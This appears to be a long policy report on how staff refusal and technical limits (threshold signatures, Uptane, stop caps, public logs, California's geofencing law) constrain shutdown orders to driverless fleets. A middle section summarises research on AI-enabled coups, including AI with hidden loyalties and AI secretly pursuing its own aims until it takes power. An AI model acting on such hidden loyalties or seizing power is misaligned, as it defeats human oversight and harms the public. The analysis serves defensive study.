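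According to Schneider's *Der Generalstreik gegen den Kapp-Lüttwitz-Putsch im März 1920* (2021), the strike began in Berlin on Sunday 14 March and spread across the country on Monday, when 12 million people took part. Trains, trams and buses stopped. Nobody delivered post, connected telephone calls or printed newspapers. Berlin's electricity, gas and water were also off by that Monday, according to GHDI, a collection of German historical documents. Kapp offered the unions a place in his government, then threatened to have strike leaders and pickets shot. Soldiers fired on strikers in several places. Kapp gave up on 17 March, the fourth day of the strike in Berlin. The unions continued the strike to press their own demands, and work resumed on 23 March.

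Historians give the strike much of the credit but not all of it. Schneider says the unions saved democracy, but also that most civil servants refused to serve Kapp and that the central bank would not pay his soldiers. Brecht, an official who was in the Chancellery that morning, credits a shallow plot, the workers' resistance and the loyalty of most of the top ministry officials "in equal measure" in his memoir, *Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920* (1966). He was praising his own civil service, but the central bank's refusal supports his account. Rosenberg, in *The Kapp Putsch and the Working Class*, adds that Kapp had no real support in southern Germany or west of the Elbe. The strike quickly made it impossible for Kapp to govern, but he was a weak opponent, and a better-prepared one might have outlasted it.

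People who are free to refuse orders may also refuse a lawful government's, and such refusals had helped Kapp. The night before, nearly all the generals declined to defend the government, on the grounds that the German army did not shoot at the German army. Many officials in the eastern provinces sided with him, and Prussia later dismissed 88 district administrators for being willing to follow the plotters.

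### Why plotters and strikers both wanted the railways

The Italian writer Curzio Malaparte compared eight attempts to seize a state in *Coup d'Etat*, a book from the early 1930s. In the chapter *Wolfgang Kapp*, he blames the failure in Berlin on Kapp's government, which occupied the ministries but forgot the main power plants and railway stations. Kapp then asked his own engineers to restart the services, but they could not.

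Malaparte thought the Bolsheviks had done better in 1917. In *The Bolshevik Coup d'Etat and Trotsky's Tactics of Insurrection, 1917*, he describes squads that mixed soldiers with people who knew the equipment. The force assigned to one Petrograd station had 25 soldiers, two sailors and 10 railwaymen, and each station squad had a telegraphist to control movements on the lines. Malaparte is not a reliable witness. He dates the paralysis of Berlin to 13 March, a day earlier than Schneider does, and Trotsky dismissed him as a "fascist theoretician". Still, his main point, that soldiers need people who can work the equipment, fits what happened to Kapp, whose soldiers held the government quarter throughout but could not get the trams running. ICNC's *Civil Resistance Against Coups* (2017), a study from a centre that promotes nonviolent resistance, likewise concludes that opponents of a coup should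 defend society rather than a particular building.

Luttwak's *Coup d'État* (2016), the revised edition of a 1968 handbook on overthrowing governments, treats some unions as forces that plotters must deal with in advance. In 1917, for example, the Russian railwaymen's union helped defeat General Kornilov's putsch by refusing to run the trains that would have carried his troops to Petrograd. After the Bolsheviks took the city in their own coup, the union protected them by threatening to strike unless the ousted prime minister negotiated. The strike would have stranded the troops trying to retake the city.

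The political theorist Timothy Mitchell argues in *Carbon Democracy* (2011) that miners, railwaymen and dockers won the right to vote, union rights and welfare by using their power to cut off a country's energy. Coal came from mines with large workforces and travelled along a few railways and through a few docks, so these workers could stop the supply by striking at a handful of places. Oil needed fewer workers, who were easier to supervise. It moved by pipeline and tanker, and a tanker could sail to another port if one was on strike.

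Coal alone cannot explain democracy, since Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had plenty of miners. But Mitchell's comparison helps an assessor distinguish the number of workers from their position in the system. A small group at a bottleneck may be able to stop more than a large group whose work can be moved elsewhere.

### What advanced AI might change

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research institute published that April, applies the refusal argument mainly to soldiers and officials. It names three risk factors:

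- Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them.
- AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect.
- A few people could gain exclusive access to AI that is exceptionally good at tasks useful in a coup, such as designing weapons, planning and hacking.

The refusal argument depends on the first of these. Forethought says that even dictators rely on other people today, and that strikes and civil disobedience "might be rendered ineffective" if AI could replace the people taking part.

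Forethought says the three risk factors depend on AI much more capable than any that existed when it wrote the report. Such systems would surpass the best human experts in fields such as military planning, and could control robots able to replace soldiers and manual workers completely. The two kinds of loyalty also matter only once governments and armies rely on these systems. AI has since become far better at work done on a computer, but a robotaxi stuck in a tunnel still needs someone with a tow truck. The report is a reason to track which jobs disappear, but it isn't evidence that strikes have already stopped working.

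In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) raise a similar worry that doesn't depend on anyone plotting to seize power. They argue that states serve their citizens partly because they need people to pay taxes, do the work and staff the police and army. They expect companies and governments to replace people with AI for ordinary competitive reasons. Unions then lose leverage, and a government can keep order with fewer officers who might refuse commands. As a partial precedent, they point to states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens.

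If they are right, a transport authority could weaken this check just by buying driverless buses to save money. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while machines still needed frequent human help, many of the people who could refuse an order would keep their jobs.

### The people behind a driverless fleet

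Driverless fleets still employ remote assistants, technicians who repair the cars, cleaners who wipe the sensors, and someone who has the keys to the depot. A walkout by the remote assistants could probably stall cars within hours, much as the backlog of requests did during San Francisco's power cut.

Some of these people also have more individual power than a driver had. A bus driver who refuses to work keeps one bus in the depot, but if only two engineers can release software to a fleet and both refuse, no car gets the new version. Brecht did something similar on a smaller scale in 1920, when he walked out with the Chancellery's metal stamps in his overcoat because he remembered how unconvincing decrees had looked without an official stamp. The nearest equivalent today is the person who controls the key that signs software updates.

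Whether a small staff is a strong check depends on whether an order needs all of them or any one of them. Suppose that each person has a 5% chance of refusing and decides independently:

| Who must cooperate | Chance that refusal stops the order |
|---|---|
| All of 50 people | $1-0.95^{50}$, about 92% |
| All of 3 people | $1-0.95^{3}$, about 14% |
| Any one of 3 people | $0.05^{3}$, about 1 in 8,000 |

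Cutting the staff from 50 to three weakens the check considerably, but letting any of the three act alone almost removes it. Requiring several people to approve a command strengthens the check.

These figures are only an illustration, because real people watch one another. In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought report, describes research by Naunihal Singh on why soldiers go along with coups. Most want to be on the winning side, so plotters seize a radio station and announce that they have already won. Control room staff may behave the same way. One open refusal could lead to several more, but there might be none if everyone believes the others have agreed.

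### Staff who obeyed

The argument also assumes that people would use their power to refuse, and often they have not. The three people in Zhengzhou did as they were told. If Reuters' account is right, the SpaceX staff who cut Starlink coverage around Kherson did too. German railway staff scheduled and drove the trains that took Jews to the death camps, and historians know of hardly any who refused.

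Germany's unions show how quickly the will to refuse can disappear. They stopped the country in 1920 but gave in to the Nazis without a fight in 1933. Schneider attributes this to mass unemployment, a divided labour movement, weakened unions and a sense that the enemy was too strong. Brecht adds that, for officials, Kapp had plainly rebelled against the constitutional president, whereas the president had appointed Hitler chancellor. People seem more likely to refuse when an order is obviously unlawful and they are not afraid of losing their jobs.

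This history shows that staff refusal was never a dependable check, so automation takes away less than the four steps suggest. Refusal was still useful in 1920, though, and a controller with fewer staff can choose them more carefully for obedience.

### Machines that refuse, and machines that fail

In principle, machines could refuse some orders themselves. Forethought recommends training AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help with a coup. It concedes that this is hard to specify, because in a constitutional crisis the authorities may disagree about what the law requires. Vehicles face a more basic problem, because they cannot distinguish a safety closure from a political one unless the order includes the reason.

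Machines that refused orders by stopping would not help either. Davidson thinks a coup could succeed with only 10% of an army's machines on its side if the other 90% responded to the confusion by doing nothing. The problem is worse in transport, because a driverless bus that parked whenever it received a doubtful order would help a controller who wanted to shut the service down. A machine meant to resist such a shutdown has to keep running, which may be dangerous if the order was a genuine emergency stop.

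Copies of the same software tend to make the same choice, whereas some people in a human workforce will usually disagree. Whoever controls the updates can also remove a rule that tells the software to refuse certain orders, so someone still has to be able to refuse that update.

Machines might instead protect people by being unreliable. A government that relied on robotaxis to move its police could not have moved them during the Wuhan failure. But unreliability only hinders a controller who needs the service to work. Forethought also considers AI systems that secretly pursue their own aims. It thinks a coup using them might succeed until the systems took power themselves, which would be no better for the public.

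### Listing the people each command needs

For each command path in a system, an assessor can list the people needed to carry out an order to withhold the service and, separately, the people needed to keep the service running for a week. Each entry should record what fails if that person refuses, how quickly the controller could replace them, and whether they would know what the order was for.

The table does this for an imaginary robotaxi company that a government has told to keep its cars out of one district on election day.

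| Person | If they refuse | Time to replace them | Would they know the purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager who authorises the closure | The order waits for another manager | Minutes, if others have the same authority | Probably |
| Map editor | Nobody enters the closure | Minutes, if a colleague is on shift | They see the place and date, but perhaps not the reason |
| Engineer who releases map changes | The closure does not reach the cars | Minutes to days, depending on who else has access | Probably not, if it looks like any other change |
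| Remote assistant | The closure still works, but cars elsewhere may stall | Days or weeks, for training | Perhaps, from passengers' questions |
| Cleaner | The closure still works, and cars go out of service over several days | A day or two | Only from the news |
| Technician | The closure still works, and the fleet shrinks over weeks | Weeks or months | Only from the news |

The table lists six kinds of staff, but only the first three could keep the district open. The other three could shut down the rest of the fleet, which might put pressure on the company but would not get anyone in the district to a polling station.

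Access records are a better source for these lists than an organisation chart, because they show who can send a command. The lists should include contractors and the staff of network and cloud companies. The assessor can ask the operator to run a harmless test order with one person absent and see whether it still goes through. The assessor can also read the message each person would receive, because an engineer who sees only "temporary safety closure" has no reason to object.

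Some systems can deny service without anyone giving a new order, as the Polish trains' date locks and Britain's prepayment meters do. The only people who could have refused were those who wrote the program or chose the setting, perhaps years earlier. An assessor should list these people too, and find out who could still cancel the instruction.

The most worrying result is a path on which one person can give the command, any of several others could carry it out alone, and all of them would think it was routine work. Buying from several providers helps, because one company's staff then cannot cut off everyone. The assessor should repeat the exercise whenever the operator automates a job on either list, and ask whether anyone at the operator has refused an order and what happened to them.

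## Choosing technical limits on a central controller

A technical limit keeps some of a controller's orders from working, whatever its staff decide. It is useful only if the controller can't remove it alone. This is hard to arrange because a supplier can often replace a machine's software, including the part that enforces the limit. A buyer should ask who could switch off each safeguard, and prefer safeguards that depend on wiring or on a key that someone else holds.

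| Measure | Whom it restrains | Whom it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Local override | Anyone giving orders remotely, including a government | Whoever is at the machine, including a thief |
| Running without a network | Network operators, and anyone who can switch off the servers | Anyone who can still send a command |
| Separating diagnostics from control | Intruders and suppliers | Technicians with a cable |
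| Gateway run by the buyer | Intruders, suppliers and the supplier's government | The buyer and its own government |
| Approval by several key holders | One manager, or a thief with one key | Holders who act together |
| Staged release with a waiting period | Careless suppliers and operators, and intruders in a hurry | Anyone willing to wait |
| Hourly cap on stops | Anyone who wants to stop a whole fleet | Anyone who wants to stop a few machines |
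| Public log | Operators, suppliers and governments that fear exposure | Intruders, and governments that don't |

None of these measures stops a robotaxi company from refusing someone's booking, because a refusal involves no command to a car. For refusals, a technical measure can at most record closed accounts in the log.

### Limits at the machine

A local override works best when it physically cuts the remote connection. In a bus, it could be a switch behind a locked panel that disconnects the modem and bypasses any relay that a remote order could open. Even a government would then have to send people to each bus to stop it. But anyone who reaches the switch can also block a legitimate remote stop. An override on the harvesters stolen from Melitopol, for example, would have helped the thieves. Having the owner keep the key reduces that risk.

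If an override button only sends a request to software, an update can make the software ignore it. In a driverless car with no steering wheel, an override that cuts off the remote controller still leaves the people on board unable to drive, so staff need a way to move the car by hand.

If vehicles can keep running without a network, a controller cannot stop a fleet just by switching off a server. A bus with a driver needs little technical help to do this. A driverless car has to be programmed to finish its trip on stored maps and then park somewhere sensible, instead of halting in its lane. The drawbacks are that its maps go out of date, nobody can help it past an obstacle, and a thief can escape a remote lock by blocking the signal. Limiting offline operation to, say, 12 hours is a reasonable compromise for a robotaxi, though not for an inverter. The safeguard fails if the machine needs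 a server to renew its permission to run.

Separating diagnostics from control lets the maker monitor wear without being able to send commands. A data diode does this in hardware. It has a transmitter on the machine's side and only a receiver on the other, so no data can travel back to the machine. The buyer gives up remote repairs, and a technician has to install updates by cable, as Singapore requires for its buses. A software setting that allows only "read" requests costs less but is weaker, because diagnostic systems normally also let a technician operate parts and install programs.

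A faulty Jeep update in October 2025 suggests that some vehicles lack this separation. Jalopnik's *Some Jeep Hybrids Bricked After Disastrous Weekend OTA Software Update* quotes a company representative saying the update was for the telematics module, which connects the car to outside networks. A fault in that module should not be able to disable a car.

### A gateway run by the buyer

The buyer can route all traffic between the machines and their supplier through its own server or firewall, like the one Ruter has been developing for its buses. It can then block unknown servers, hold an update until someone has tested it, and send the update to ten vehicles before the rest. Encryption may keep the buyer's staff from reading a message, but they can still delay it or limit how many vehicles receive it at once.

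Competent people must be on duty at night to let urgent repairs through the gateway. The supplier may also refuse to honour a warranty if its fixes arrive late. A component with its own SIM card bypasses the gateway, possibly without anyone noticing.

A gateway also gives the buyer new power over the fleet. If the gateway can create commands, the buyer's managers, or a government that pressures them, can use it to stop every vehicle. The gateway should therefore be able to block and delay commands, but it should not hold a key that can sign them.

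### Approval by several key holders

An employee who refuses to send an order cannot stop it if a colleague can send it alone. To prevent this, designers can give several people a secret key each and program the machine to ignore any order with fewer valid signatures than a set number, called the threshold. *Signing Keys*, part of the manual for the software-signing service Repository Service for TUF, gives an example in which five people each hold one key offline. All five take part in a setup ceremony, which sets how many of them must sign later changes.

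A calculation with invented probabilities illustrates the benefit. If each of $n$ independent holders would approve an abusive order with probability $p$, and at least $k$ must approve, the order passes with probability

$$P=\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}\,p^{i}(1-p)^{n-i}$$

Suppose each holder independently approves with probability $p = 0.3$. With a threshold of three out of five, exactly three holders approve 13.2% of the time, exactly four 2.8% and all five 0.2%, so the threshold is met about 16% of the time. If each holder can be reached in time with probability 0.9 and approves once reached, the same formula with $p = 0.9$ gives the chance that a legitimate stop succeeds.

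| Who must approve | Abusive order passes | Legitimate stop succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 30% | 90% |
| Three of five | 16% | 99% |
| Four of five | 3% | 92% |
| Five of seven | 3% | 97% |

Requiring four of five holders is much safer against abuse than requiring three of five, but about one legitimate stop in 12 then fails at the first attempt. Requiring five of seven gives nearly the same protection with fewer failed stops, but it means training two more people and keeping them on call.

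These figures depend on the holders deciding independently. If they all obey one superior, an abusive order passes whenever that superior approves it, so the chance of it passing can return to 30%. The chance can be higher still if the controller can count on two of the five holders. When three approvals are required, only one of the other three holders has to agree, and the order passes 66% of the time. When four are required, it passes 22% of the time. The holders should therefore work for different organisations, and nobody should be able to dismiss more than one of them.

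The machine that receives an order has to count the signatures on it. In many offices, several people click "approve" and a server then signs the order with a single key. Anyone who controls that key can skip the approvals, and the machine will still accept the order.

### How Uptane signs updates

Uptane, a published security framework for updating vehicle software, uses signing in a way that can limit the damage from a stolen key. It has two repositories. The image repository holds the software packages and a signed description of each, including its size and hash. People control it and change it fairly rarely. The director repository assigns packages to vehicles and is mostly automated.

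1. The vehicle's main update computer sends the director a signed list of the software it already has.
2. The director checks the list against its own database and signs instructions that name the control units to update.
3. The vehicle downloads the signed information from both repositories and checks the signatures, version numbers and expiry dates.
4. It accepts a package only if both repositories describe the same one and the file matches its hash.
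5. The control unit that will run the package checks it again before installing it. Units with little computing power may do a shorter check that relies on the director.

Each repository also divides its signing among four roles. The root role names the valid keys for all the roles and sets how many signatures each needs. The targets role describes the packages. The snapshot role lists which descriptions belong together, so that an attacker can't combine genuine packages that don't work with one another. The timestamp role signs a notice of whether there are updates, and someone who steals its key can't use it to approve software.

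This design is strong against its intended threat, an intruder who can take over one repository but not both. It does not protect against malicious software inside a properly signed package, or programming through a vehicle's diagnostic port. A manufacturer that runs both repositories can still send any software it likes, and so can a government that can compel the manufacturer.

Selective denial is also possible under Uptane. Five people might approve a package that closes certain roads, believing it is meant for a flood, and the automated director could then send it only to the cars that serve one district. A stop command might not pass through Uptane, because the framework governs only software updates.

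A buyer can close part of this gap. The standard allows more than two repositories, and a vehicle can require matching signed information from every one on its list. A transport authority could run a third repository, and its buses would then reject any update it had not signed. The list is stored in the vehicle, so the buyer has to make sure the supplier can't shorten it alone.

### Slowing an order down

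The Jeep update shows why a staged release should include a waiting period. The maker cancelled the update on the evening of 10 October, but that did not help vehicles that had already downloaded it.

The first stage of an update has to include enough cars to reveal a fault. Suppose an update disables one car in 100 within a day. If 40 cars get it first, the chance that at least one fails is $1-0.99^{40}$, or 33%. With 400 cars, it is 98%. A sensible plan might start with 40 cars in case the fault is common, then expand to 400 before updating the whole fleet.

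Delaying an update prolongs the danger when the update fixes a safety fault, and it gives attackers more time to exploit a known weakness. A dishonest supplier could also evade the waiting period with code like the date locks in the Polish trains, which would behave normally through a two-week trial and act months later. The delay restrains such a supplier only if someone independent reads the software during that time.

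An hourly cap on stop orders limits how quickly anyone can stop a large number of machines. A car has no record of how many others have received the same order, so a separate signing device, which the transport authority could hold, would have to keep count. It would sign at most a fixed number of stop orders an hour, and the cars would reject any order without its signature. At 50 an hour, stopping a fleet of 5,000 would take 100 hours, which leaves time to object.

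The rate at which crews can clear stopped cars is a good guide to how many cars a central controller should be allowed to stop per hour. If crews can clear 20 an hour and the cap is 50, blocked cars can accumulate at 30 an hour. For inverters, the cap should count megawatts instead of devices, since one large solar plant can produce more power than thousands of home solar systems.

The cap has to count machines affected rather than messages sent, because a single map edit can close a road to the whole fleet. Machines also have to keep working offline, or the controller could get around the cap by switching off a server. Even a well-designed cap is weak against selective denial. With a cap of 50 an hour, a controller would need little more than a day to cut off as many people as received red codes in Zhengzhou.

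### A public log that nobody can quietly edit

A log of updates and stop commands lets outsiders find out what a controller did, though it doesn't block anything. Each entry contains a hash of the entry before it. If someone alters or deletes an old entry, the hash stored in the next entry no longer matches the entry before it, and anyone with an earlier copy of the log can see the change. Several outside bodies should keep copies and compare them, because a dishonest operator could otherwise show different versions to different people.

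The log is a much stronger safeguard if machines reject any order that lacks proof it was logged. Otherwise, the controller can hide orders by leaving them out.

If the operator published full log entries immediately, a list of stopped cars could reveal where someone was, and an entry about a stolen lorry could warn the thief. The operator can instead remove names from each entry, publish its hash immediately and publish the text a month later. Anyone could then detect a change made in between, because the text would no longer match the hash. An entry could still be misleading, for example by recording a political closure as a "temporary safety measure", so each one should state the place, the number of machines affected and who requested the order.

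### What UN Regulations 155 and 156 require

Two UN regulations set minimum rules for vehicles in the countries that apply them, which include the EU's members and Japan but not the United States. One of them, *UN Regulation No. 155* (UN Economic Commission for Europe, 2025), covers cyber security. It requires a manufacturer to have a certified system for managing security from the design of a vehicle type until the last vehicle of that type is off the road. The certificate lasts at most three years. The manufacturer must assess each vehicle type against a list of threats, protect it, test the protection and report at least once a year on new attacks. An approval authority checks the documents and tests a vehicle of that type.

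The list rightly includes staff who abuse their access, attacks on servers that vehicles rely on, and tampering with remote immobilisers, but it omits orders that the maker's management approves or that a government forces the maker to send. For servers that a service depends on, the prescribed remedy is a way to recover from an outage, and the vehicle does not have to keep running in the meantime. The risk assessment goes to the approval authority, so buyers who want to read it have to ask for it in the contract.

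UN Regulation 156 (UN, 2021) covers software updates, which it defines as packages that upgrade software to a new version. It therefore does not cover a command telling a vehicle to stop. The regulation requires manufacturers to protect updates from tampering and to record each update's purpose and target vehicles. Manufacturers keep these records and show them to the authorities, not the public.

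The vehicle's user must be "able to be informed" before an update, but nobody has to ask for the user's consent. The definition of a user includes an employee of the manufacturer, so on a literal reading, a manufacturer could meet the requirement by informing its own staff.

After a failed update, the vehicle must be able to return to its previous software or enter a "safe state", meaning one without unreasonable risk. A vehicle that cannot move can meet that definition. A Volvo (2026) service bulletin for Volvo and Mack trucks from model year 2021 onwards uses the same term for a truck that won't start. The truck blocks its starter during a wireless update, and if the update fails critically, the starter stays blocked until someone releases it with a diagnostic tool. This sensibly prevents driving with half-installed software, but a haulier without the tool can't start the truck.

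Neither regulation requires a local override, a buyer's gateway, a cap on stops or a public log. Countries adopted amendments to Regulation 156 in November 2025, but these concern software identification numbers, according to *UN R156* (2025) by GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle rules. However, GlobalAutoRegs also notes that a UN working group considered proposals on the remote operation of automated vehicles in April 2026.

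A buyer outside these countries can still ask for the matching industry standards. Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, lists them in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* as ISO 21434 for security and ISO 24089 for updates.

### When safety needs a fast order

Every limit that slows an abusive order also slows a legitimate urgent one. If a driverless car is heading into a crowd, there is no time to collect four signatures before stopping it. If new software makes thousands of cars ignore red lights, a cap of 50 stops an hour would dangerously delay stopping them all.

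The number of people who must agree to a stop could rise with the number of vehicles affected. A police officer at the scene or a single remote assistant could stop one car at once, while closing a district would require three of five holders to agree and stopping the fleet would require five of seven. This suits fires, crashes and stuck vehicles, which make up most emergencies, but not a dangerous fault in every car.

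For that case, a single holder could stop the fleet immediately, with an order that expires after two hours unless enough others confirm it. Two hours may still cover a whole demonstration or the last part of polling day. The same person should not be able to renew the order, and its use should trigger a review.

The holders could also agree in advance that any one of them may lower the fleet's top speed, halt new trips while current ones finish, or return the cars to their previous software. These milder orders strand fewer people than a full stop, but they only help with problems that someone foresaw.

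The best arrangement for most fleets is probably to allow quick stops for single machines, keep milder orders ready for the whole fleet, and require full approval for anything more. Slow approval may also do less harm than operators fear. Waymo restricted freeway driving the day after its cars entered a Bay Area construction zone, so an hour spent collecting signatures would have made little difference. The design must still permit any stop that the law requires operators to allow.

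### Tests before accepting delivery

A buyer should run these tests in a closed yard, with the supplier's agreement and before making the final payment:

1. Cut every connection and record what still works after an hour, a day and a month.
2. While the machine is offline, set its clock forward past several months of dates and see whether it still starts. Then take it to an independent workshop and try again.
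3. Have the supplier send a stop command while someone uses the local override. Repeat this after the next major update.
4. Ask the supplier to send an update with one signature too few, then an outdated version with valid signatures. The machine should reject both.
5. Interrupt an update halfway. Find out whether the machine will run, and who has the tool to release it if it won't.
6. Set the hourly cap to two and try to stop three machines, first with separate orders and then with one map change.
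7. Send a harmless stop order and look for it in the public log. Compare the entry with the machine's own record.
8. Call the key holders at 3am on a Sunday and time how long a legitimate stop takes.

### Signs that a safeguard exists only on paper

A system can support several signatures and still accept just one. *fioctl keys tuf updates set-threshold*, a manual page from the device-software company Foundries.io, gives a default threshold of two signatures for production software but only one for the root role. The root role decides which keys count, so one person with a root key could appoint new signers and bypass the two-signature rule. The customer can raise the root threshold, and a buyer should ask to see the actual setting.

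Other warning signs appear in the records. If approvals always arrive within seconds, the key holders are probably not reading the orders. If most releases take the emergency route, the waiting period rarely applies. A gateway that has never delayed a message may be letting everything through. If several keys are kept in one safe, anyone who can open it can use them all, even if they are assigned to different people.

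A supplier may also offer a certificate instead of the test result the buyer asked for, or demonstrate an override on a specially prepared vehicle. The buyer should choose the vehicle and find out whether the supplier can change the safeguard's settings remotely. If so, the safeguard works only as long as the supplier allows it.

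## Writing the law on who may order a shutdown

The law has to settle who may sign a shutdown order and for what reason, even if a machine counts the signatures. California has such a law for driverless cars, Section 38751 of its Vehicle Code, which was part of the 2024 bill AB 1777 and took effect on 1 July 2026. It is good at making companies respond quickly to emergency officials, but it has few safeguards against an official who misuses the power.

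### What section 38751 requires

Counsel Stack's *California § 38751* (2024) reproduces a state law that requires a company with driverless cars on public roads to run an emergency phone line. Someone who knows the situation of all the company's cars must answer within 30 seconds. That person must be able to immobilise a car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. Each car also needs a two-way voice device, so that a firefighter standing beside it can reach an operator just as quickly. If a car has an override system, the company must give police and firefighters access to it in an emergency and train them to use it.

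California therefore requires companies to have the kind of remote control that Ruter has been trying to block on its Oslo buses. The section doesn't specify grounds for using remote immobilisation. It requires the operator to be able to immobilise a car but doesn't expressly require the operator to do so on request, though an operator speaking to a police officer will probably comply.

To clear an area, an official can send an "emergency geofencing message" that identifies the place by its address, junction or coordinates. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The deadline applies only to the company's instruction, so the cars may take much longer to leave, and some may be unable to move. On 4 July 2026, three days after the law took effect, several Waymos ran out of battery in heavy traffic in San Francisco and had to wait for tow trucks, according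 to KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026).

#### Who may send the order, and why

The officials who may send a message include dispatchers, first responders and all peace officers, and the section's list "is not limited to" these people. Under California law, peace officers include city police and sheriffs' deputies, but also parole officers, game wardens and investigators for the state dental board. The sender needs no particular rank, and nobody senior has to approve the order.

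The section defines an emergency as "a sudden, unexpected occurrence demanding immediate action" to prevent or reduce harm to life, health, property or essential public services. This definition is the best protection against misuse, because a march announced the week before is neither sudden nor unexpected. But a spontaneous protest may be both, and "property" covers a shop window as well as a hospital. The official also doesn't have to show that keeping driverless cars away would help.

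The message must state how long it lasts, based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency, and an official may extend it where necessary. There is no limit on the duration, the area or the number of extensions. But an order expires unless an official extends it, so a street will not stay closed for months because someone forgot to reopen it.

An official can give the order by any commonly available means of communication. Agencies that want to use the power notify the company, which then has 30 business days to supply the necessary details. The section doesn't require the company to check that a message is genuine, so a company with no check of its own might obey an intruder who had found the right phone number.

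The order applies to places, so nobody can use it to have a named person's account closed. It also covers heavy driverless trucks, though the section exempts them from the rules on voice devices and overrides.

#### The planned events that legislators dropped

An earlier version of the bill gave officials more grounds. The Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 1777* (2024), an analysis of the April 2024 text, lists a collision, an obstruction, a construction zone, a crime scene and a planned event for which the area was being closed. The final law omits this list. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1777* (2024) show that legislators also changed "geofencing message" to "emergency geofencing message".

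A court could reasonably infer that legislators did not want officials to use the power for planned events, although legislators may have dropped the list for other reasons. But they widened the order from a company's cars in the affected area, as in the earlier text, to its whole fleet.

### What the regulations add

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted detailed rules in April 2026. *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, which covers commercial service, requires companies to certify that they will meet the two-minute deadline and keep cars out of the geofenced area for as long as the official specifies. It adds no maximum duration, log of orders, later review or protection for assemblies. Companies must report immobilised cars every quarter, but not the geofencing orders they receive.

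A draft from a year earlier would have made the power broader. In California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), an emergency included "any risk to public safety", and an area stayed closed until the agency that had issued the order reopened it. SFMTA (2025), San Francisco's transport agency, objected that having to lift every order would burden dispatchers and that the statute let orders expire on their own. After comments like this, the department went back to the statute's wording and so kept the automatic expiry, according to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026).

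The department's public summary is still looser than the law. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes a closure as a response to "a public safety issue" that lasts "for the duration of the incident". An officer who had read only the summary might close a march route without realising that the statute requires an emergency, so police training should use the statutory definition.

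### The case for the power and the case against

Fire crews have good reason to want the power to order a shutdown. In June 2023 a car run by Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors later closed, stopped in a San Francisco road and blocked emergency vehicles on their way to a mass shooting. In a December 2025 letter, SFMTA (2025) described firefighters who reached an overturned car with injured people inside and found as many as five or six driverless cars lined up nearby. They couldn't tell whether the cars would move, so they built barriers to protect themselves and their patients. The agency also reported waits of up to 90 minutes for company staff to reach stuck cars.

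A geofence could keep more cars from arriving at such a scene, but it cannot move one that has already failed. In July 2026 NHTSA also warned robotaxi companies to stop blocking first responders and wanted changes by the end of the month, according to KFBK News Radio's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026). Later that month Kevin Mullin, a Democratic congressman, announced a bill on coordination between the companies and emergency crews, and the city's mayor backed it, according to The Voice's *San Francisco officials back robotaxi federal bill following Waymo incidents* (2026).

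The main objection is that one officer at the edge of a demonstration could keep every driverless car away from it, and riders might think the company itself had closed the area, as Waymo did during the Los Angeles protests. Under the US Constitution, an officer's restrictions on the time and place of a protest must not depend on its message, must be narrowly tailored and must leave people other ways to make their point. But people can't challenge an order if they don't know it exists.

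The penalties also encourage companies to obey orders that their lawyers doubt. The department may restrict or suspend a company's permit if its cars enter a closed area, but section 38751 sets no penalty for an official who sends an improper order.

The danger to crews and patients justifies the power and the two-minute deadline, but not secrecy afterwards, since a dispatcher can record an order in seconds. There seems to be no public record of anyone using the power in its first five months. That is only weak evidence that nobody has, because neither officials nor companies have to publish the orders.

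### The regulator's power to shrink a fleet

The DMV has a separate power to restrict companies whose cars it considers unsafe. Under Article 3.8 it can reduce the number of cars in an area, bar them from certain places or types of road, limit the hours or weather in which they operate, and require a person on board. The DMV's summary of the regulations also lists limits on speed.

The department normally has to give 30 days' written notice, but it can act immediately against an "imminent hazard". *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reported that the department cited such a hazard for November's freeway order. After an immediate restriction, the company has five days to ask for a hearing, which the department must hold within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force in the meantime. The department must lift it once the company shows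 that it has dealt with the problem.

These rules are much better than the ones for geofencing, because they require a safety reason, offer a hearing and specify what will end the restriction. But the department's director, or an employee the director appoints, conducts the hearing, and only the company can request one, so riders and cities can't. Article 3.8 also doesn't require the department to publish a restriction, so the delay in announcing the freeway order didn't violate it.

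An official could also threaten to shrink an operator's fleet to get something unrelated to safety, such as passengers' travel records. Requiring officials to publish their reasons for each restriction would make this harder, but if the operator gave in, there would be no restriction to explain.

The permit rules will affect more people once they can buy driverless cars. A maker must not let a privately owned car drive itself on public roads unless the car has the latest validated updates. It must also tell buyers that they can use self-driving only while the maker keeps its permit. An owner who distrusts an update therefore cannot refuse it and keep using self-driving on public roads. Owners could also lose self-driving because of a dispute between the maker and the state.

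### Limits to borrow from other laws

#### Communications

California already has a stricter shutdown law for phones. In August 2011 BART, the San Francisco area's regional railway, cut mobile service in some underground stations to prevent a demonstration over a police shooting. Two years later the state added section 7908 to its Public Utilities Code. Officials now normally need a court order before interrupting phone or internet service for public safety. The judge must find probable cause that people are using or will use the service unlawfully, that serious and immediate danger would follow without the cut, and that the cut is narrow enough to respect free speech.

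If there is an immediate danger of death and no time to find a judge, officials can cut the service first, but they must normally apply to a court within six hours. The law also applies when a company cuts service at the government's request, so officials cannot use such requests to avoid the court. A street closure around a fire cannot wait for a judge, but a legislature could easily copy the rules on urgent cases and government requests.

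Section 706 of the federal Communications Act of 1934 shows the risk of drafting a shutdown power broadly. It lets the president close radio stations after proclaiming a war, a disaster or another national emergency. Closing wired networks requires a war or the threat of one, and the power expires no later than six months after the war or threat ends. Mobile networks use radio, so a government lawyer could argue that the looser rule covers the links to a driverless fleet, a use that legislators in 1934 could not have considered.

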